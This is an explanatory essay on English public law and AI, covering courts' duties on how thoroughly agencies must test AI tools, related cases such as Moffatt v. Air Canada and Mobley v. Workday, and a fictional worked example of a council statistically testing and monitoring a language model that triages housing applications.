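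But someone has to set the audit standards, and Canada's directive does not. If agencies wrote their own, a weak audit could earn deference, and judges would be in the same position as Stevens. Caputo accepts that his scheme would need testing specific to each field, as well as monitoring and legal safeguards. Judges should also defer only on the system's general reliability, not on its output in a particular case. An audit showing that a tool is right in 99% of cases does not rebut a person's proof that it was wrong about her.

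A government department in England with a good audit would already be hard to challenge successfully, because under *Plantagenet Alliance* the judge looks at what material the authority had. English claimants would gain more from the dossier, which would give them much of the evidence that Sales and Sinclair say they lack.

### The case against a stricter duty

Officials make mistakes too, and departments seldom measure them. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, argue that an AI tool should be judged by whether it does a specific task better than people do. They cite research showing that American disability benefit decisions vary markedly between officials, and that judges' sentences vary with the defendant's race. One study they cite estimated that using algorithms for bail decisions could reduce jailing by up to 42% with no increase in crime. Another found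 that algorithms could help inspectors identify up to 600% more violators of water pollution rules.

Few departments measure a new recruit's error rates for each group of claimants before she decides her first case. If judges demand this only for software, a department has a reason to keep a slower and less accurate process that nobody tests.

Delay also harms people. Suppose an office decides 10,000 claims a month and gets 8% of them wrong, and a tool would reduce that to 6%. Six more months of testing would mean 1,200 wrong decisions that the tool would have prevented. Proving such an improvement also takes a lot of work. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance, the office would need about 2,500 decisions made with the tool and 2,500 made without it. At 20 minutes each, checking them would take one person about a year, and a small council might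 have no one to spare.

The debate is also about who should decide how much testing is enough. Sinclair quotes the Court of Appeal's statement in *Pantellerisco*, a case about Universal Credit, that designing such a system involves "practical and political assessments" that judges are not equipped to make. Sales cites a 2021 case, *A*, in which the Supreme Court warned against asking judges to work out statistically whether a policy creates an unacceptable risk of unfairness. *Plantagenet Alliance* leaves the choice of inquiries to the public body for similar reasons. A judge who ordered a larger sample would be making the department spend money on testing that it might prefer to spend on caseworkers.

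These are strong arguments, but the comparison with people supports testing more than it opposes it. Coglianese and Lai advise administrators to ask whether a tool is likely to outperform the existing process, and a department can't answer that without measuring both. Researchers who did this in Colorado's unemployment office found that officials worked about as well without the language model. The argument about delay also depends on this comparison. If the tool would raise the error rate from 8% to 10%, the six months of testing would prevent 1,200 wrong decisions. The office can't know whether the tool would raise or lower the rate until it tests.

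Automation can also rapidly repeat a mistake across a large number of cases, as Sales notes, whereas one official's bad habit affects only her own. Coglianese and Lai reply that a single algorithm may be easier to correct than hundreds of officials, which is true once somebody has found the mistake.

Serious failures take much less testing to detect than small improvements. If the tool raised the error rate from 8% to 20%, the office would need only about 130 decisions of each kind, or a little over two weeks' work, for the same chance of noticing. A judge can expect a department to have done a test of that size without demanding the one that takes a year.

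A judge also does not have to design the test. In *Bridges* and the legal aid case, the judges ruled against the authority without settling the experts' main disagreements. Judges would have a weaker basis for ruling if they had to choose between two measures of fairness or decide whether 500 files were enough.

The objections therefore matter most in the middle row of the first table, where a department has done some testing and the claimant wants more. For most decisions, Huq's approach looks better, because under it courts would rule against departments that have no idea how well their software works and leave the others a choice. Craig's more searching review is easier to justify where a mistake could deprive someone of liberty or life, since judges already scrutinise such decisions more closely.

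Parliament could set more specific requirements than judges can. According to Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is examining whether automated decisions by public bodies need new legislation. The Commission considers judicial review "not well-suited" to scrutinising these decisions. In an earlier lecture, Sales (2025) said judicial review would probably fill gaps between regulations and might also give public bodies some guidance in advance.

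### Private companies

Public law does not bind most private deployers, so an airline or an employer has no Tameside duty unless it is carrying out a public function. It may still have to answer similar questions if someone sues it for negligence or discrimination.

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The chatbot linked to another page of the website, which said that customers could not apply after travelling. Air Canada refused Moffatt's request for a refund.

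The case went to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, held that the company owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people, which he called "a remarkable submission". He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (He seems to have added up the original fares wrongly, which cost Moffatt $10.)

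Rivers did not say what testing would have been enough, and Air Canada did not tell him what kind of chatbot it used. The company could have listed its refund rules, asked the chatbot about each one in several ways, and compared the answers with its policy, which might have taken an afternoon.

In one respect, negligence is stricter than the duty to inquire. Rivers decided for himself what reasonable care required, while a judge reviewing a ministry asks only whether its choice was rational. But Moffatt had to show a duty of care, reasonable reliance on the wrong answer and a financial loss. Someone whose job application is silently rejected by software may be unable to show any of these. The ruling also comes from a small claims tribunal, so other courts do not have to follow it.

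A rejected job applicant is more likely to use discrimination law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says employers using Workday's software turned him down for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. He sued the company in 2023. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed part of the case, *Mobley v. Workday*, to continue. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, she accepted that Workday could be the employers' "agent" because they had plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

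On 22 June 2026, Lin let most of a further set of claims proceed, according to Sellers (2026) in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. One alleges that the software uses gaps in a person's work history as a sign of disability. Lin had dismissed an earlier version of this claim; the new version, according to HR Dive, tied one plaintiff's rejections to screening based on medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin refused to let Workday appeal early her decision to allow age claims based on disparate impact. Such claims challenge a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended the harm.

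No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates. The company says that its technology considers only job qualifications and that it rigorously tests its products. But a model can produce unequal results without using a protected characteristic, as DWP's fraud model did for non-UK nationals. Workday's tests could help it at trial if they measured whether results differed between groups.

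Sellers reports that lawyers and the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law hold employers responsible too, for checking the tools they buy. He also cites Stanford research finding that a hiring tool can pass a bias audit overall and still systematically screen people out. Suppose a tool advances 50% of both Black and white applicants across two equally common kinds of job. For warehouse jobs it advances 60% of Black applicants and 40% of white ones, and for office jobs the figures are reversed. The supplier's overall audit would find no racial disparity, but a company that hires only office staff would be using a tool that favours white applicants.

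Discrimination law still gives employers a weaker reason to investigate than *Bridges* gives the police. A disparate impact claim depends on the tool's results, so an employer can lose despite careful testing, or avoid liability under that rule without any testing if its tool happens to be fair. By contrast, Edward Bridges won his equality argument without having to show that the software was biased.

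Contracts can also determine who pays for a mistake. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the MPs and peers of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, calls British law on AI "patchy and confused". The committee says powerful technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often less able to spot the risks. It wants a new AI law and regulator, with responsibility resting on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. That is usually the developer if the harm comes from a flaw in a model's training, but it is the airline if an airline's chatbot misstates its refund policy.

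## A worked investigation by a council

In this fictional example, an English council receives 12,000 housing applications a year and wants a language model to sort them into urgent and ordinary. The model gives each application a label and a short reason, and an officer then reads the application and decides which queue it joins. Urgent applicants get a call within a day, while others wait about six weeks. About one application in five is urgent, or 2,400 a year.

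The law requires some of the steps in the council's investigation. Others come from guidance, mainly *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), a testing framework for the British public sector that departments can adapt. The rest are good practice.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| State the legal question | Required by law (*Tameside*) |
| Define the harmful error | Recommended by guidance |
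| Measure how officers do without the tool | Good practice |
| Set a limit for adoption in advance | Recommended by guidance |
| Read the developer's documents | Recommended by guidance |
| Build a labelled local test set | Recommended by guidance |
| Compare groups of applicants | Required by law, as far as is reasonable (equality duty) |
| Repeat runs to check consistency | Good practice |
| Test officers with the tool | Recommended by guidance |
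| Compare a simpler alternative | Good practice |
| Record the decision | Recommended by guidance; data protection law requires an impact assessment if the risk to people is high |
| Monitor and retest | Recommended by guidance; the equality duty also continues after launch |

A court might treat some of the recommended steps as necessary under *Plantagenet Alliance*. The share of urgent cases that the tool misses is probably so central that it would be irrational for the council to go ahead without knowing it.

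### The legal question

Section 184 of the Housing Act 1996 applies when a council has reason to believe that an applicant may be homeless or threatened with homelessness. The council must then make the inquiries it needs to decide whether the person is eligible for help and what duties it owes them.

This threshold is low, because the officer only has to decide whether anything in the application gives the council reason to believe that the person may be homeless or about to become so. If the council told the tool to find people who are probably homeless, it would be applying the wrong test, however accurate the tool was. For example, if a woman writes that she is sleeping on her brother's sofa and he wants her out by Friday, the council has to make inquiries, even though she may turn out to have somewhere else to go.

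Urgency also matters when the council allocates social housing, which it can do only under its own published scheme. According to the housing charity Shelter's *Local authority duties on preference in housing allocation*, a council can give additional preference to some groups with urgent needs. The tool's instructions must therefore match that scheme too.

Data protection law affects how officers use the label. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, treats refusing housing support as a significant decision. ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives an example of automated decision-making in which a hospital system sorts patients by urgency without meaningful human involvement. If the council let the tool send applications straight to the six-week queue, the Article 22C safeguards would probably apply. The guidance was not yet final in mid-November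 2026, when ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still called it forthcoming.

### The harmful error

The tool can mark an ordinary case urgent, which wastes an officer's time, or mark an urgent case ordinary, which can leave a family on the street. The council therefore concentrates on the second error:

miss rate = urgent applications marked ordinary ÷ all urgent applications

A miss rate of 9% would affect 216 people a year. One of Boban's examples is a model that must reach 90% accuracy, but here a tool could reach 90% while missing half of the urgent applications, if it got everything else right.

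### How officers do without the tool

The council takes a random sample of 5,000 past applications. A senior officer reads each one without seeing the original decision and labels it urgent or ordinary. A second senior officer rereads 500 of them to find out how often two experts agree. At 10 minutes a file, the first reading takes 833 hours, or about half a year's work for one person.

The senior officer finds 1,000 urgent cases. The original officers had marked 100 of these as ordinary, so their miss rate was 10%. The council can also use the labelled files as the test set for the tool.

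The sample has to be random. If the council took its urgent test cases only from those officers had marked urgent, it would leave out every urgent case they had missed. Officers would appear to make no mistakes, and the council would never test the tool on the cases that people find hardest.

Any measured rate is uncertain because another sample would give a slightly different result. The council calculates a 95% Wilson interval, a range of true rates that fit the result:

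interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured error rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. If the tool missed 9 of 100 urgent cases, the interval would run from about 4.8% to 16.2%. If it missed 90 of 1,000, the interval would run from about 7.4% to 10.9%. The first result can't show whether the tool is better or worse than the officers, who miss about 10%.

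The textbook confidence interval works badly in small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains that the interval shrinks to nothing as the error rate approaches zero, so a tool that made no mistakes in 30 cases would look certain to be perfect. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared several methods in simulations and recommends Wilson's method for yes-or-no results.

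When a test finds no errors, the council can use a quicker calculation. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the test finds no errors in 300 cases, the true rate could still be about 1%, which for this council could mean 24 missed urgent cases a year.

### A limit set in advance

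Before testing the tool, the council decides to adopt it only if officers using it miss fewer than 8% of urgent cases, with the top of the 95% interval also below 8%. Officers currently miss about 10%, and the councillors want a clear improvement before they pay for software. They have to choose the limit themselves and be able to defend it, because statistical analysis can't determine whether missing 8% is acceptable.

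Applying the limit to the top of the interval favours larger tests. Officers can miss 23 urgent cases in a test with 430 and still pass, but only two in a test with 100.

The council sets two other limits. Officers using the tool may mark no more than 10% of ordinary cases urgent, because even that would add 960 applications a year to the urgent queue. If the tool's miss rate for any group is five percentage points higher than for other applicants, the council has to explain or fix the gap before launch.

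Boban recommends documenting targets such as a maximum error rate at the start of a project. After months of work and a signed contract, a project team could easily persuade itself that a 9% error rate was acceptable.

### The tool on its own

The council reads the developer's system card and usage policy, which takes a day or two. It checks whether the developer restricts this use, which languages the model handles badly and which version the supplier has installed. It also negotiates a contract that entitles it to test the tool and to receive notice of updates.

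The council then runs the tool on the test set, and the tool misses 90 of the 1,000 urgent cases. To check consistency, the council runs every file through the tool five times. It misses about 90 urgent cases in each run, but not always the same ones. It misses 60 every time and another 75 only in some runs.

Running the tool again won't catch the 60 files it always misses, so officers read them to find out what they have in common. For the other 75, which it misses in only some runs, the council could run the tool three times and accept "ordinary" only if all three runs agree. If each of those files has a 40% chance of a miss in any one run, all three runs will miss about five of them, and total misses will fall from 90 to about 65. This would also mark more ordinary cases urgent. The council still uses 1,000 cases in its calculations, not 5,000, because the five answers about each file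 tend to be alike.

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025), a study of homelessness services, shows why this check matters. Using real records of 1,584 households in St. Louis, the researchers asked two language models which household in each of many pairs needed help more, then turned each model's answers into a ranking. They did this twice with each model. The correlation between a model's two rankings was between 0.03 and 0.48, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The models were much smaller than those a council would probably buy today, because the researchers kept the confidential records on their own computers.

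A council that wanted to rank urgent cases would need a further test. A model can say that A is more urgent than B, B more urgent than C, and C more urgent than A. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measured how often such circles occurred within a run:

consistency = 1 − (number of circles ÷ largest possible number of circles)

They compared three small models on four sets of housing and hospital records. Llama had the fewest circles on all four, but Qwen's rankings changed least between runs. A council that checked only one kind of consistency could therefore choose the wrong model. Neither measure detects consistent bias.

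### Comparing groups of applicants

*Bridges* requires the council to take reasonable steps to find out whether the tool works worse for some groups. The number of urgent cases it needs from each group depends on the size of the gap it wants to detect:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The council needs about 430 urgent cases from each group to detect a difference between a 5% miss rate in one and a 10% miss rate in the other.

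Applicants who need an interpreter make up 5% of the total, so the test set contains only about 50 of their urgent cases. The council therefore has to oversample, deliberately including more cases from that group. Over four years the group made about 2,400 applications, of which about 480 were urgent. A senior officer has to read them all, which takes another 400 hours. The council uses the extra files only to compare groups, because adding them to the main test set would distort the overall miss rate.

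For some groups, even four years of files are not enough. Gypsy and Traveller applicants make up 1% of the total, which gives 96 urgent cases. If the tool missed eight of them, the Wilson interval would run from about 4% to 16%. The tool might be as good for this group as for everyone else, or much worse. The council still has several options:

- **Look for a large gap.** Compared with several hundred other cases, 96 are enough to detect a miss rate of about 16% against 5%.
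- **Combine results with other councils.** Five similar councils using the same tool would have about 480 cases between them.
- **Test edited copies.** The council makes two versions of 300 urgent files that differ only in the applicant's name and stated ethnicity. Suppose the tool misses only the Traveller version in 20 pairs and only the other version in five. If ethnicity made no difference, the chance of a split at least that uneven would be about 0.4%.
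- **Read every error.** Eight files are few enough to discuss one by one, preferably with people who know the community.

Edited copies show whether the tool reacts to a person's ethnicity, but not whether it correctly handles the group's real applications, which may describe different problems, such as losing a place to park a caravan. If the council still can't tell, it could have officers sort this group's applications without the label, which would take little time at 120 a year.

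### Officers with the tool

The officers will make the decisions, so the council has to test how well they decide when they use the tool. In experiments on human review, wrong suggestions sometimes misled people who would have been right alone.

Twelve officers sort 860 urgent and 860 ordinary files from the test set. The council randomly chooses half of each kind to be sorted with the tool's label, and the officers sort the rest without it. The trial takes each officer about 24 hours. Half the files are urgent, compared with a fifth in normal work, which may make the officers more alert than usual. A realistic mix with the same number of urgent files would need 4,300 files in total.

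| Method | Urgent cases missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 43 of 430 (10.0%) | 7.5% to 13.2% |
| Officers with the tool | 22 of 430 (5.1%) | 3.4% to 7.6% |
| Tool alone | 90 of 1,000 (9.0%) | 7.4% to 10.9% |

The tool wrongly marked 39 of the 430 urgent cases in its half of the trial as ordinary. Officers corrected 20 of these and accepted 19. They also overruled three correct urgent labels, so they missed 22 urgent cases in total. The top of the interval for the miss rate is 7.6%, so the tool meets the 8% limit. Officers using the tool marked 5% of ordinary cases urgent, well within that limit.

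The officers accepted almost half of the tool's wrong "ordinary" labels. To help them catch more of these errors, the council could have the tool quote the sentences that most suggest urgency, or hide the label until the officer has made a first choice. The council would have to test either change before relying on it.

### A simpler alternative

The council could add six questions to its application form, such as whether the applicant has somewhere to sleep tonight and whether anyone has told them to leave. Fixed rules would then mark the case urgent or ordinary. Many councils already use simple rules to sort applicants when they allocate housing. Shelter's *Local authority allocation schemes* describes banding, which groups people by level of need, as generally easier for applicants to understand and simpler for councils to run than a points system.

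Simple scores can do better than language models. In St. Louis, Pokharel and colleagues compared the models' rankings with the questionnaire score that local services used. For single adults, the score better predicted who received intensive help (0.69, against 0.62 for the better model, where 0.5 is chance). For families and young people, neither the score nor the models predicted much. Who received help also depended on available housing, so receiving it is only a rough measure of need.

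The fictional council applies its six questions to the same 1,000 urgent cases, using answers already in the files. The questions miss 120 cases and the tool misses 90. Only 50 cases are missed by both, so if the council treated a case as ordinary only when both methods agreed, it would miss 5% of the urgent cases before an officer had read anything. It would also have to check how many ordinary cases this approach marked urgent. If the questions alone had missed about 90, the council would have had little reason to buy the tool.

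### The record

The council records the legal question, its limits, the number of cases and errors in each test, the results for each group, and who approved the launch. It includes the bad results, such as the 19 wrong labels that officers accepted. In court, a record of a weakness and the reasons for accepting it would be better evidence than a file that omits the weakness. Boban similarly recommends that someone consciously sign off any remaining gap between groups and give reasons.

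According to the ICO's draft guidance, an organisation must do a data protection impact assessment if its automated decisions are likely to put people at high risk. The council's officers make the decisions, but it does an assessment anyway because officers who followed the label too readily might not count as meaningfully involved. It also publishes a transparency record, which the government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* recommends but does not require for the wider public sector, including councils.

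### Monitoring after launch

CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), a blog post introducing Boban's framework, says evaluation is not about proving once that a system works. Missed urgent cases are in the ordinary queue, so the council has to look for them there. Each month a senior officer rereads 200 randomly chosen cases from that queue without seeing the tool's label. The officer rereads each case within a few days of the original decision, so that an applicant whose urgent case was missed doesn't wait six weeks.

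If officers keep missing 5% of urgent cases, about 10 of the roughly 770 applications that join the ordinary queue each month will be urgent, or 1.3%. The council uses a control limit, which is a level that normal chance variation should rarely reach:

control limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p at 1.3% and n at 200, the limit is 3.7%, or 7.4 cases. If a monthly check finds eight or more urgent cases, the council suspends the tool. Officers then go back to sorting without it and reread the cases in the ordinary queue. A suspension would happen by chance in about one month out of 200. If officers' miss rate tripled to 15%, each monthly check would have about a 50% chance of leading to a suspension, so the council would probably notice within two or three months.

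A rule based on monthly counts can be too slow for the worst errors, so the council also investigates immediately if a missed case involves violence, a child or someone sleeping outside. Every year, it reviews groups that are too small for monthly figures, using all the checks so far.

These checks are separate from the officers' own reading of every application. The ICO says occasional spot checks can't count as meaningful human involvement, because some people's decisions would never be checked. The checks take about 400 hours a year. If the tool saves officers four minutes per application, or 800 hours a year, they use up half the time saved. Officers also find about 120 more urgent cases a year with the tool, which is a stronger reason to keep it.

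Boban warns that staff can lose the skills they would need if a system failed. The council therefore has officers sort one application in 20 without the label. It also rehearses switching the tool off.

When the supplier changes the model, the council reruns the test set before the new version goes live. Suppose the old version missed 90 urgent cases and the new one misses 85. Even though the total has fallen, 40 of the 85 may be cases that the old version got right. Officers read those 40 to see whether the update has made things worse for a particular kind of applicant. The council also repeats the officer trial if the update could change how much officers rely on the tool, for example because the new version writes more persuasive reasons. Caputo's proposal would go further and treat some updates as changes to the rule itself.

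The council doesn't give the test files to the supplier, who could tune the model to them. It also replaces some of the files each year, because the reasons people lose their homes change.

### A use with lower stakes

The council also wants the model to summarise its housing team's weekly meetings. According to the ICO, summarising a meeting is unlikely to have a significant effect on anyone in most cases. The council checks the usage policy and where the supplier stores the data, then tries the tool on 30 past meetings. If it finds no serious mistakes, the rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three. This is acceptable because people who were at the meeting will read the summary and can correct it. The council doesn't need an officer trial or a control limit, but it would need to check more carefully if the summaries became the official record of decisions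 about particular families.

Other uses fall between these two. *Cutting admin not corners* (MHCLG Digital, 2026) reports that the housing ministry's digital team worked with councils in late 2025 and found that officers spend much of their time pulling information together and drafting documents, including personalised housing plans. A mistake in a plan could harm a family, but the officer who interviewed them is well placed to notice it. A council that wanted a model to draft these plans could reasonably start by checking 200 or 300 drafts against the officers' notes. It would need to count omissions separately and find out how many of them the officers noticed.
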